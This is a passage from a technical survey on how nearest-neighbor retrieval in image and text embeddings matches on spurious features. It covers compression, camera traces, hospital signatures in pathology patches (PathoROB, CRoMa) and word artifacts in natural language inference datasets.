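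A neighbor search doesn't always match images on file format. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, used DINOv2 embeddings to score 1,500 images from GenImage by their average distance to the five nearest of 1,000 other natural images, the reference set. The score separated generated from natural images with an AUROC of 0.568, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. After they saved every image as a JPEG of the same quality, the AUROC was 0.567. If the format had strongly affected the distances, the first AUROC should have been clearly higher, because the reference images were all JPEGs and the generated ones were not. This fits DINOv2's low sensitivity in the kNN experiments, but it doesn't show what CLIP would do.

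Sensitivity to processing can also be useful. Stojnić and colleagues trained encoders on images whose compression strongly predicted their class, which made the encoders more sensitive to compression. A single-neighbor classifier detected generated images better with embeddings from these encoders than with embeddings from an encoder trained on the original ImageNet. When the label describes how an image was made, low-level traces may be part of what the label means.

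### Traces of the camera

A researcher can recompress an old photograph but can't retake it with another camera. Ramos and colleagues therefore collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, dating from January 2000 to August 2024, along with the Exif data that cameras write into image files. The dataset, FlickrExif, records each camera's make and model and settings such as exposure time and aperture. No photographer contributed more than ten images per month.

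A photograph's subject is correlated with the camera and settings used to take it. For example, Ramos and colleagues note in the documentation of *FlickrExif* that night photographs may have higher ISO values (a measure of the sensor's sensitivity to light), so a classifier that only recognizes night scenes could appear to be reading the ISO value. To prevent this, they covered the central 95% of each photograph and left only the edges visible. With the centers covered, the encoders could no longer identify what ImageNet photographs showed. The classifiers identified cameras and settings more accurately on uncovered photographs, so the subject probably gives clues.

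With every image-text encoder, the classifier identified the camera's manufacturer from the edges alone more than 20% of the time, and with some, more than 30%. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11.1% of the time. None of the self-supervised encoders reached 30%, but they gave the best results on some other camera settings. The three groups of encoders differed less on camera features than they had on processing.

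In their ICCV conference paper, Ramos and colleagues found much weaker camera traces in self-supervised encoders and in SigLIP, an image-text encoder from Google. They later gave all encoders the same image and crop sizes and covered the center only after cropping. The encoders that had seemed nearly insensitive then scored well above chance. Some of the earlier difference probably arose because each encoder's own cropping had removed a different amount of the visible edge.

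To study neighbors, Ramos and colleagues used whole photographs and distinguished only between smartphones and other cameras. They measured the percentage of each photograph's nearest neighbors that came from the same type of camera. The table gives the average for each of six encoders.

| Encoder | Training | 10 nearest | 50 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | images and text | 70.0 | 67.6 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 59.0 | 56.4 |
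| MoCo v3 | images alone | 58.3 | 54.8 |
| ConvNeXt | labels | 57.1 | 55.2 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 54.1 | 53.0 |
| ViT | labels | 53.1 | 52.4 |

These percentages mean little without the base rate, which is how often neighbors would share the query's camera type if the camera had no influence on distance. If a proportion p of the photographs come from smartphones, two photographs picked at random share a type with probability

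p² + (1 − p)²

The base rate is 50% when the two types are equally common and 58% when smartphones make up 30%. CLIP's 70.0% would be much less striking against a 58% base rate. Ramos and colleagues balanced the types for their classifier test, where guessing gives 50%, but they don't state a base rate for the neighbor counts.

Among the 50 nearest neighbors under ViT, 52.4% shared the query's camera type. The base rate can hardly be higher than that unless ViT places photographs from the same type of camera further apart than others, so it is probably close to 50%. On average, about seven of CLIP's ten nearest neighbors share the query's camera type, when about five would be expected by chance. DINOv2's figure of 54.1% is only slightly above the base rate.

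Some of CLIP's excess may come from subject matter rather than camera traces. People may photograph different things with phones than with other cameras, and the dataset also covers years before smartphones existed. Neighbors that match on subject would then share a camera type more than half the time, even if the camera left no trace. DINOv2 also groups images by what they show, so its low figure suggests that this effect accounts for only a few points. But the two encoders may respond to different aspects of a scene, so the 16-point gap between them may not come from camera traces alone.

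### The same scene from two cameras

For a cleaner test, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They kept the angle and conditions the same and used automatic exposure and white balance. They call the 1,460 images PairCams. The task is to take one photograph as the query and find its partner among distractors, which are photographs of other things.

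The partner always comes from the other type of camera. In one version of the test, the distractors come from the query's type of camera, and in the other, they come from the partner's. If the scene is the class and the camera type is the confounder, the partner is an SO neighbor. Distractors from the partner's type of camera are OO neighbors, which are always further away than the partner in the two-number example, so the camera can't cause a mistake. Distractors from the query's type are OS neighbors, which can rank ahead of the partner, as in neg-same.

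Ramos and colleagues measured recall@1, the share of queries for which the nearest image was the partner, a photograph of the same thing from the same angle. Every encoder did worse when the distractors shared the query's camera type. One encoder's recall fell from near-perfect to below 0.85, so a photograph of something else was closer than the partner for more than 15% of queries. Image-text encoders lost the most and self-supervised encoders generally the least. The ResNet50 of Stojnić and colleagues lost 3.5 points.

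The cameras in PairCams range from a 2004 compact model to recent phones. A person might notice differences in color or noise between their pictures, but would be unlikely to conclude that two pictures of the same object show different things. Unlike the Flickr neighbor counts, the PairCams result can't be due to phone owners preferring certain subjects, because each subject appears once with each type of camera.

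Cameras cause similar mistakes in person re-identification, the task of finding other images of the person in a query. In *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification*, Song, Park and Lee (2025) clustered the embeddings of seven models and measured how closely the clusters matched a grouping by camera, from 0 (no relation) to 100 (identical). In CUHK03-NP, a dataset that none of the models had trained on, a perfect grouping by person would score 0.1, because each person appears about equally in front of each camera. The models scored between 1.6 and 17.6. One model scored 13.7 even though its training had used camera labels to counter this problem.

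Song and colleagues also examined how changing the camera affects an embedding. For one model with 384-number embeddings, they took pairs of images of the same person from two cameras and subtracted one embedding from the other. In the coordinates that varied most between cameras, the differences pointed in similar directions for different people. Changing the camera thus acts much like the term βa in the two-number example, adding roughly the same amount whoever is in the picture.

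Subtracting each camera's average embedding from its images improved retrieval, so the shared offset had been causing some of the false matches. About half of the improvement came from 50 of the 384 coordinates. The cameras in this task differ in more than their sensors. People probably appear at different body angles in different cameras, and Song and colleagues found that correcting for body angle as well as camera improved retrieval further. Brightness and sharpness also affected the embeddings. Some of these differences are easy to see, unlike the traces of JPEG compression.

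### A defect detector and a new resizing method

A change in processing that affects every query equally does little to a vote, as all-diff shows. It can do much more damage when a system compares distances with a fixed threshold. Kauffmann and colleagues built such a system, D2Neighbors, to find manufacturing defects. It stores only images of flawless products u₁, u₂, … and gives a new image x the score

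o(x) = softmin ‖x − uⱼ‖², taken over all stored images j

The softmin is a smooth version of the minimum, so the nearest stored images largely determine the score. The system reports a defect if the score is above a threshold. It compares pixel values directly, without an encoder.

They tested it on MVTec-AD, a collection of product photographs, and kept the five of its 15 categories in which this simple method worked well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. The average F1 score was 0.92, and the system missed 4% of defective items. Then they changed how the new images were shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels. They had been using nearest-neighbor interpolation, which copies single pixels from the original and leaves jagged detail. They switched to resizing with antialiasing, which smooths the transitions between pixels and, if anything, made the images better. The F1 score fell to 0.80,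 and the system missed 26% of defective items.

Kauffmann and colleagues had found a likely reason before making the change. They used LRP to divide the scores among pixels and among coarse and fine detail. Much of the score came from the actual defects, but a part came from irrelevant background pixels, and most of that part was fine detail. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let D be the squared difference that a defect makes, and let nₓ and nᵤ be the amounts of fine noise in the new image and the stored one. If the two kinds of noise are unrelated, the squared distance is on average

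D + nₓ + nᵤ

Antialiasing removes much of nₓ. Every score falls, the threshold stays where it was, and items with a small D drop below it.

Two variations support this explanation. Kauffmann and colleagues replaced the squared pixel differences with absolute differences, which give small, widespread deviations more influence, and the F1 score fell even further, from 0.93 to 0.74. When they instead blurred all images before comparing them, to remove most fine detail, the score fell only from 0.94 to 0.93.

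The problem also affected PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that uses an encoder. PatchCore compares embeddings of image patches with those of stored patches from flawless products, and its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85 after the same change. Showing an inspector the nearest stored images wouldn't have helped with either detector, because all the stored images show flawless products. A cracked pill has flawless neighbors whether the detector catches the crack or misses it.

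## Tissue images matched on the hospital they came from

Pathology provides the best measurements of how often neighbors match on a spurious feature. Public collections of tissue images record where each slide came from, so a researcher can sort every neighbor into SS, SO, OS or OO. Researchers call the source a center, because it can be a biobank or company as well as a hospital.

### How a laboratory marks its slides

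A laboratory preserves a tissue sample, cuts it into thin slices, stains them and scans them. The standard stain colors cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink, but staining recipes, slice thickness and scanners differ between laboratories. A scanned slide is too large for an encoder to process whole, so software cuts it into small squares called patches. Grisi and colleagues note that in Camelyon, the set of lymph node images from Dutch hospitals, patches from Utrecht are markedly more purple than those from Nijmegen.

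Tissue images from different hospitals differ in more than color. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers to identify the center an image came from, using the embeddings of nine pathology encoders. Accuracy was above 90% for most encoders on lung tumors from five centers and almost perfect on lymph nodes from two hospitals. After stain normalization, which recolors all patches to match a common reference, accuracy for most encoders was still above 80% on the lung tumors and above 97% on the lymph nodes.

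Scanners probably contribute much of the signature. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) mapped embeddings from the pathology encoder Phikon-v2 for patches from five Dutch centers. Embeddings from the three centers with the same scanner model formed a single cluster, while those from the two centers with other scanners each formed a separate one. Patients also differ between centers, so part of a signature may be biological.

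A signature that a linear classifier can detect may still have little effect on distance, as with compression. In the 2024 study, Kömen and colleagues therefore measured distances from one query, a tumor patch, to thousands of other patches, half tumor and half normal. Tumor patches from the other hospital were about as far away as normal patches from the query's own hospital. This comparison used only one query, but later work repeated it for whole datasets.

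### Five cancer types from five centers

De Jong and colleagues took 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American collection. The patches came from five centers and covered cancers of the breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach. Not every center had every cancer type, so the researchers used the 20 available combinations of center and cancer type, with ten slides per combination and ten patches per slide.

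They tested ten pathology encoders. For each one they found the 50 nearest neighbors of every patch and computed a robustness index, the number of neighbors with the query's cancer type divided by the number from the query's center. In terms of the four kinds of neighbor, counted over all queries, this is

R = (SS + SO) / (SS + OS)

The index is above 1 when SO neighbors outnumber OS neighbors. It would be about 1 if neither cancer type nor center affected distance, because two randomly chosen patches are as likely to share a cancer type as a center. The five cancer types have 500, 500, 400, 300 and 300 patches, and so do the five centers, so the probability is 21% for both.

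Virchow2 was the only one of the ten encoders with an index above 1, at 1.2. With the other nine, a patch's neighbors shared its medical center more often than its cancer type. UNI2-h and the original Virchow each had an index of 0.93. Phikon-v2 had an index of 0.74, lower than the 0.84 of its predecessor, Phikon.

To find out whether these neighbors cause wrong labels, de Jong and colleagues examined the mistakes of a kNN classifier. For each misclassified patch, they checked which center the neighbors that had voted for the wrong class came from. They did this only for breast and colon cancer, the two types with patches from all five centers. If the center had no influence, one in five of these neighbors would come from the query's own center. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The share was above one in five for every encoder.

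The 95% applies only to mislabeled patches and doesn't show how common mislabeling was. Someone reviewing a colon patch that the classifier had labeled breast cancer would have seen breast cancer patches with the same staining and scanner as the query.

De Jong and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the embeddings. With Phikon-v2, the classifiers identified the center with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. Encoders that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, so the researchers questioned whether accuracy on cancer type partly depends on center signatures. In this dataset, someone who knew only a patch's center could guess its cancer type correctly 25% of the time, no better than always guessing breast, so the center could help only in combination with other features.

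### PathoROB and its revised index

The SS neighbors count in both the numerator and the denominator of the first index, which pulls it toward 1. Suppose the 50 neighbors of a typical query are 40 SS, 1 SO and 9 OS. The index is 41/49, or 0.84, which looks like a mild problem, although nine of the ten informative neighbors match on the center. PathoROB, the benchmark that de Jong went on to develop with the Berlin group, leaves the SS neighbors out:

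robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

The index is 0.1 for the same neighbors. It runs from 0, when all informative neighbors match on the center, to 1, when they all match on the class.

The PathoROB paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, the benchmark has about 100,000 patches from 28 biological classes and 34 centers, divided into four datasets. The table follows the description by Grisi and colleagues. Its last column gives k, the number of neighbors that count toward the index. PathoROB finds the value of k at which each encoder's kNN vote predicts the class most accurately, then takes the median over all encoders.

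| Dataset | Classes | Centers | Patches | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | tumor and normal lymph node tissue | 2 | 20,400 | 11 |
| TCGA 4×4 | 4 cancer types | 4 | 5,760 | 71 |
| Tolkach-ESCA | 6 types of esophageal tissue | 3 | 9,000 | 61 |
| TCGA 2×2 | 94 pairings of two cancer types with two centers | 26 | 112,800, with repeats | 61 |

Each dataset has the same number of patches for every combination of class and center, so knowing the center alone does not help predict the class.

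BIFOLD reports that all 20 encoders in the study had robustness deficits and that linear classifiers could identify the center with 88% to 98% accuracy. Larger encoders trained on more diverse data and encoders trained on images with text did best. Ramos and colleagues had found image-text encoders to be the most sensitive to JPEG compression, so training with text evidently doesn't have the same effect on every spurious feature. Encoders can also improve after training. Filiot and colleagues raised the average index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87 by fine-tuning them.

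How serious the problem looks depends on the dataset. SO neighbors outnumber OS neighbors when the index is above 1 in the first form or above 0.5 in the second. Only one of de Jong's ten encoders met this condition, but 19 of the 20 that Grisi and colleagues tested on TCGA 4×4 did. Phikon-v2 scored 0.55 on that dataset. Both sets of patches come from TCGA, but the cancer types, centers and neighborhood sizes differ.

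The index's neutral value isn't 0.5 on every dataset. In Tolkach-ESCA, a query has about 1,000 possible SO neighbors (its own tissue type from two other centers) and about 2,500 possible OS neighbors (five other tissue types from its own center). If neither tissue type nor center influenced distance, the index would be about 0.29. The 20 encoders scored between 0.62 and 0.96, so they did better on this dataset than a comparison with 0.5 suggests.

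### A margin for every patch

Grisi and colleagues have three objections to PathoROB's index. It ignores distance when counting neighbors, so an encoder that places SO neighbors much closer than OS neighbors can get the same score as one that does the opposite. It gives one number for a whole dataset, which can hide a group of patches with very poor neighbors. And a patch with no SO or OS neighbor among its k nearest contributes nothing to the index. On Camelyon, only 10% to 46% of patches contributed, depending on the encoder, so the index compares encoders on different patches.

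The first objection mattered little when Grisi and colleagues tested it. Weighting each neighbor by its distance changed no encoder's score on Camelyon by more than 0.07 and left the ranking nearly the same. Missing patches can matter more. UNI's index of only 0.108 on Camelyon suggests that the hospital dominates its embeddings, but fewer than 10% of the patches contributed to that figure. For a typical patch, the SO and OS neighbors are almost equally close.

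Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), has no fixed neighborhood. For each patch, they search outward until they have found the five nearest SO examples and the five nearest OS examples. They exclude patches from the query's own slide, which could be near-duplicates. If d_SO and d_OS are the average cosine distances (1 minus the cosine similarity) to the two groups, then

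CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

The margin lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when the same class at another center is closer than another class at the same center, and negative when it is farther. Multiplying all of an encoder's distances by the same number doesn't change the margin.

The duck in the meadow shows what CRoMa measures. With α = 1 for the bird and β = 2 for the background, the cosine similarity was −0.6 for the waterbird on water (SO) and 0.6 for the landbird on land (OS). The distances are 1.6 and 0.4, and the margin is (0.4 − 1.6)/2 = −0.6. For any α and β, the margin in this example works out to

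(α² − β²) / (α² + β²)

The votes for the duck on the pond were the same for any α and β. CRoMa gives the ratio between α and β because it compares examples in which the two features conflict.

The table shows results on Camelyon for six of the 20 pathology encoders and for DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs. Class and center accuracy are balanced accuracies of a kNN vote with k = 11, in percent. The last two columns give the median ranks of the nearest SO example and the nearest OS example among the 20,400 patches.

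| Encoder | Class accuracy | Center accuracy | PathoROB index | Median CRoMa | Patches at or below 0 (%) | Nearest SO | Nearest OS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9 | 111 | 476 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3 | 92.7 | 0.842 | 0.19 | 9.2 | 114 | 694 |
| UNI2-h | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37.0 | 379 | 570 |
| UNI | 98.2 | 99.9 | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1 | 933 | 414 |
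| Phikon-v2 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2 | 2,909 | 269 |
| Hibou-L | 97.1 | 100.0 | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3 | 9,089 | 327 |
| DINOv2-B | 91.9 | 91.2 | 0.561 | 0.05 | 34.5 | 32 | 50 |

Of the 20 pathology encoders, 13 had a positive median margin and seven had a negative one. DINOv2-B was worse than all of them at telling tumor from normal tissue, but its median margin was higher than that of 11 of them. Training on tissue images therefore made many encoders better at recognizing tumors without making the tumor count for more than the medical center.

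On the two other datasets for which Grisi and colleagues report full results, median margins were higher, ranging from −0.01 to 0.40 on TCGA 4×4 and from 0.11 to 0.58 on Tolkach-ESCA. But on all three datasets, the worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin for every encoder.

Class accuracy is a weak predictor of these differences. Across the 20 encoders, its rank correlation with the median margin was 0.56, while center accuracy's was −0.94. Center accuracy predicted PathoROB's index equally well. For ranking encoders, either index adds little to a simple test of how well the neighbors identify the center, but CRoMa also shows which patches are affected.

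### Accurate votes from Hibou-L

Hibou-L is the most extreme case. Its neighbors identify the center without error, and for 99.3% of patches the nearest OS examples are at least as close as the nearest SO examples. The median margin is −0.44, so for a typical patch the nearest SO examples are about 2.6 times as far away as the nearest OS examples. In the duck example, β would be about 1.6 times α. Yet a kNN classifier with this encoder labels 97.1% of the patches correctly.

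Suppose the query is a tumor patch from Utrecht. The store holds about 5,100 other tumor patches from Utrecht (SS examples), and the nearest normal patch from Utrecht (an OS example) comes at about rank 327. The vote uses only the 11 nearest neighbors, so it includes no OS examples. Nearly all of these neighbors have the right class and come from Utrecht.

The nearest tumor patch from Nijmegen, the other hospital, ranks about 9,089th in closeness to the query. At most 5,100 of the closer patches can be tumor patches from Utrecht, so at least 3,900 are normal tissue.

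Only 12.1% of patches had any SO examples (same class, other hospital) or OS examples (other class, same hospital) among Hibou-L's 11 nearest neighbors. For 98.4% of those patches, all such neighbors were OS. So few patches had either kind partly because PathoROB chooses the k that gives the most accurate vote, which tends to be small because the nearest examples are mostly SS (same class, same hospital). Across the encoders, SS examples make up 86% to 93% of the neighborhood on Camelyon.

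As with the duck in the meadow, the label depends on how many SS examples the store holds. If it had no tumor patches from Utrecht, the nearest neighbors of a Utrecht tumor would mostly be normal tissue from Utrecht. Grisi and colleagues didn't run this test, but Kömen and colleagues ran a similar one with linear classifiers in the 2024 study. In their most extreme training set, every tumor patch came from Nijmegen and every normal patch from Utrecht. The test patches had the opposite pairing, so every training patch was either SO or OS for any test patch. This is the neg-same setup from the compression experiments, with the center in place of the JPEG version.

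Accuracy was above 90% with balanced training data but fell below the 50% expected from guessing with the extreme training set. It had already dropped considerably when 83% of the Nijmegen patches and 17% of the Utrecht patches were tumors, although that training set still had 2,500 non-tumor patches from Nijmegen and 2,500 tumor patches from Utrecht. Stain normalization helped, but accuracy in the extreme case stayed below 50%.

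In *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) tested whether a reference patch was closer to a patch of the same class from another center (SO) or to a patch of another class from the same center (OS). Random guessing would pick the same-class patch half the time. On lung tissue from three TCGA centers, the same-class patch was closer in only 18% to 44% of comparisons, depending on which of five pathology encoders they used. When all three patches came from one center, the figure was 63% to 69%. The encoders could thus distinguish tumor from normal tissue to some extent, but a difference in center usually outweighed the difference in tissue.

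On two sets of breast cancer slides, the results were closer to chance, at 40% to 64% and 45% to 57%. In the examples Zhang and colleagues show, the wrong choice often had the same color as the reference. Their comparisons used sampled patches rather than each query's nearest ones, so the percentages reflect distances across a dataset more than distances to a query's nearest neighbors.

They also gave the same images to general-purpose multimodal language models and told them to compare cells and tissue structure and ignore staining. On the lung tissue, these models chose correctly 47% to 59% of the time. That was better than any of the pathology encoders but close to chance, so some of the comparisons may be hard even without any influence from the hospital.

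### From patches to whole-slide diagnosis

A diagnosis usually concerns a whole slide, and a system that combines thousands of patches might average out errors on individual patches. A hospital's signature is harder to average out because all the patches on a slide share it.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested this on four diagnostic tasks involving skin, breast and lung cancer, each with two classes and two centers. They used six pathology encoders and two aggregators, trainable networks that combine the patch embeddings into one diagnosis per slide without nearest-neighbor voting.

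They built training sets of equal size in which class and center were increasingly correlated. Their measure of correlation, Cramér's V, is 0 when class and center are independent and 1 when each class comes from only one center. With two equally large classes and centers, a V of 0.5 means that three quarters of the cancer slides come from one center and three quarters of the benign slides from the other. Class and center were always uncorrelated in the test slides, so a system that relied on the center would lose accuracy.

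Accuracy fell across encoders and tasks as V rose. Most combinations of encoder and aggregator became much less accurate, but two encoders trained on images with text, CONCH and KEEP, remained accurate on one of the breast cancer tasks even at high V. The bias in the patch embeddings therefore affects the diagnosis when that bias helps predict the labels in the training data.

Carretero and colleagues summarize each system by the area under its accuracy curve from V = 0 to V = 1, which is roughly its average accuracy over that range. With the simpler aggregator, CONCH averaged 85.0% over the four tasks, and KAIKO, the weakest encoder, averaged 67.3%. Some of this gap may exist even without any correlation. The choice of aggregator also affected accuracy. On lymph node slides, CONCH scored 79.1% with one and 66.2% with the other. ComBat, a standard statistical correction that removes differences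 between centers from the embeddings, lowered the score in 34 of 48 cases.

The strong correlations in this experiment are artificial. In the slides the researchers drew their training sets from, V is below 0.1 for all four tasks. But real collections can be less balanced, for example when one center contributes mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones.

Grisi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with linear classifiers on patch embeddings. Encoders with higher median CRoMa lost less accuracy as the correlation increased, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on the three datasets. The rank correlations were 0.64 to 0.85 on patches from centers absent from the training data. So among these encoders, those with more vulnerable neighbor votes tended to have more vulnerable linear classifiers too. PathoROB's index predicted the losses about as well as CRoMa did.

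They also tested four encoders that produce a single embedding for an entire slide, using 1,000 prostate biopsies from Radboud in the Netherlands and Karolinska in Sweden. A neighbor vote identified the center with at least 98.7% accuracy for all four. Only PRISM had a positive median margin (0.26). MOOZY had the highest class accuracy, 97.1%, but its median margin was slightly below zero. TITAN and Prov-GigaPath had median margins of −0.30 and −0.41.

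As the correlation between diagnosis and center increased from 0 to 1, linear classifiers on the MOOZY and PRISM embeddings lost an average of 6.5% and 7.8% of their accuracy above chance. Those on the TITAN and Prov-GigaPath embeddings lost 18.9% and 24.5%. When the researchers replaced the two classes with six grades of increasing severity, all four encoders had negative medians. That dataset also contained other slides, so the finer grading may not be the reason for the negative medians.

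All of these whole-slide tests concern diagnosis or grading, and the researchers introduced the correlations themselves. *HERO* (2026) notes that the field still lacks whole-slide robustness tests on real prognostic and predictive tasks across institutions. Standard accuracy measures may also miss some scanner effects. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study in which researchers digitized the same slides on different scanners. The predictions ranked the cases about equally well across scanners, but their calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, varied. A hospital that applies a fixed probability threshold could then get different diagnoses from the same slide after replacing its scanner, much as the defect detector missed more defects after a change in resizing.

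## Texts matched on single words and surface patterns

A sentence can share a word with thousands of other sentences. The best-studied cases of such matches come from natural language inference (NLI), where a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (labeled "neutral").

### Words that predict the label

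An NLI label describes the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, so the hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal it. "Nobody is outside", for example, contradicts some premises and follows from others. But in SNLI, a large dataset from Stanford, the hypothesis alone reveals a good deal about the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports training a small language model on SNLI twice. The model reached 89.4% accuracy with both sentences and 61.6% with only the hypothesis, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

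Researchers call the patterns that cause this "annotation artifacts" because they come from the people who wrote the hypotheses. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) summarizes earlier findings that entailed hypotheses often restate the premise in more general terms, such as "outside" for "playing in a park", and that contradictions often contain a negation or a word like "sleeping".

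Other patterns involve both sentences. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for spurious features in MNLI, a similar collection, and checks whether classifiers rely on them. Pairs that share many words tend to be labelled "entailment", and those with a negation in the hypothesis tend to be labelled "contradiction". Both types of classifier tested relied on all three measures of word overlap, which had average effects of 11 to 15 percentage points on the prediction.

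### What removing a word does to the neighbors

Wallace and colleagues used nearest neighbors to find out which words a text classifier depended on. They applied Papernot and McDaniel's layer-by-layer search and retrieved 75 neighbors per layer. The conformity of a prediction is the proportion of these neighbors that belong to the predicted class. Writing c(x) for the conformity of the original prediction and c(x₋w) for the support that the same class has after word w is removed, the importance of the word is

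g(w) = c(x) − c(x₋w)

For SNLI they searched two layers, which gives 150 neighbors. Suppose 135 of them have the label "contradiction", so the conformity is 0.9. If only 60 of the 150 neighbors have that label after "nobody" is removed, the conformity falls to 0.4 and the importance of "nobody" is 0.5. The neighbor vote was about as accurate (81.0%) as the network's usual output (81.2%).

Wallace and colleagues then took hypotheses that contained known artifacts and ranked all their words by importance, once using conformity and once using the network's confidence. The table gives the average ranks for some of the artifacts, with 1 being the most important.

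| Word | Label it goes with | Rank by conformity | Rank by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | contradiction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| cat | contradiction | 1.42 | 3.62 |
| sleeping | contradiction | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| no | contradiction | 2.53 | 5.74 |
| tall | neutral | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| sad | neutral | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| outside | entailment | 4.08 | 4.80 |

"Nobody" was the most important word every time it appeared in a contradiction. The classifier may still have used the premise. If the premise describes a dog and the hypothesis a cat, a careful reader who compares the two would also pick "cat" as the word that creates the contradiction.

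In one example, the premise described a man in a blue shirt, and the classifier labeled "a man is wearing a black shirt" as entailed. The importance scores gave more weight to "wearing", although the correct label depended on the color.

These scores use only the neighbors' labels, so nobody has to read the neighbors. Wallace and colleagues looked at the neighbors and found none that a person could make sense of, either in SNLI or in a collection of movie reviews. A user shown the neighbors would have had trouble spotting the artifacts that the scores revealed.

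### From color words to "not"

Rajani and colleagues had more success examining neighbors two years later. They trained BERT on 1,666 SNLI pairs and looked at the neighbors of pairs it mislabeled. In one mislabeled pair, a premise about jumping men in white and orange shirts entails that a man's feet are off the ground, but BERT labeled the pair a contradiction.

The four nearest training examples were all labeled "contradiction", and none involved jumping. In the first, a boxer wears purple shorts, but in the hypothesis both boxers wear black pants. In the second, a woman in a purple dress and black boots drinks from a glass bottle, which is plastic in the hypothesis. The third describes a woman in purple and brown with a black dog, and the fourth describes a runner in purple and black passing an orange cone. If color words are the confounder, these are OS neighbors, which have the wrong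 label but the same kind of word as the query.

The four examples also share descriptions of clothing, so color is not the only possible explanation. Rajani and colleagues checked the color explanation with LIME, which estimates each word's influence on a prediction by altering the input. Color words were among the most influential.

They then trained BERT on a set expanded to 8,330 pairs by counterfactual augmentation, in which crowdworkers had edited one sentence of each original pair just enough to change the label. BERT now labeled the pair about the jumping men correctly, and LIME no longer ranked the colors highly. The new neighbors were all labeled "entailment". In one, boys playing ball are not dancing, and in another, people sitting on rocks are not standing.

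These four look like good matches because, as in the query, each hypothesis denies something that the premise rules out. They also all contain a negation, as the query does. With negation as the confounder, they are SS neighbors, and their closeness could come from either the reasoning or the word "not".

A second query suggests that the word mattered. Its hypothesis describes one man as dressed for a night out and the other as not, and the correct label is "neutral". After training on the original pairs, BERT labeled the query correctly. Three of the query's four nearest neighbors were neutral, and none had a negation in the hypothesis. After training on the expanded set, BERT labeled the query a contradiction, and all four neighbors had "not" in the hypothesis. Three were labeled "contradiction" and the fourth "entailment", apparently by mistake, since its hypothesis denies what its premise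 describes.

The frequency of "not" rose from about 37% in the original training data to about 60% in the expanded set. Inserting "not" is one of the smallest edits that can turn an entailment into a contradiction, which may explain the increase. Rajani and colleagues don't break these frequencies down by label, but BERT's accuracy on entailment examples containing a negation fell by 10% after the expansion, as one would expect if BERT had learned to associate "not" with contradiction.

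BERT's performance fell more when Rajani and colleagues removed the most frequently retrieved training examples than when they removed random ones. Raising the proportion removed from 10% to 30% lowered performance by another 6%, compared with 4% for random removal. The test doesn't separate neighbors that matched on color words from the rest, so the evidence on color comes from the individual query and the LIME check.

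### How training moves a word

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024) traced how a neutral word acquires the meaning of a label. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to classify Amazon reviews selected so that every review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative.

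Before training, the words closest to "movie" included "film" and "music". After training, they included "flawed" and "disappointing", and "book" had moved close to "perfect" and "remarkable". Chew and colleagues measured how much the sentiment of a word's 100 nearest words changed during training. The score was 67.4 for "movie", which they had tied to a label through an artificial pattern in the reviews, and 0.03 for "film", which they had not. When they trained on reviews without the pattern, "movie" scored 0.09.

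The classifier was 95.7% accurate on test reviews that followed the pattern, but only 53.3% accurate, barely better than guessing, on reviews from the unfiltered data that contained one of the two words. These results come from an ordinary classifier, and the neighbors were single words, not training reviews. A kNN classifier using the same encoder would probably find negative reviews near almost any review that mentions a movie, but Chew and colleagues didn't test one. In the two-number embedding (αy, βa), where a represents the presence of the word, training on reviews that follow the pattern increases β.

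### Word overlap between premise and hypothesis

HANS is a test set designed to detect classifiers that treat shared words as a sign of entailment. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" contain the same words, but neither entails the other. HANS covers three versions of this mistake. A classifier may predict that a premise entails any sentence made from its words, any unbroken sequence of its words, or any complete grammatical part of it.

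Rajani and colleagues tested whether a neighbor vote helps. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on about 163,000 NLI pairs from another collection and used the vote only when a model's confidence was low. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three columns cover pairs without entailment, where relying on overlap leads to the wrong answer, and the last covers all pairs.

| Model | Any shared words | Unbroken sequence | Grammatical part | All pairs |
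|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.3 | 30.6 | 18.2 | 52.4 |
| BERT with kNN | 25.4 | 30.6 | 24.6 | 52.4 |
| RoBERTa | 78.7 | 79.6 | 52.7 | 59.3 |
| RoBERTa with kNN | 79.4 | 80.8 | 54.7 | 59.6 |

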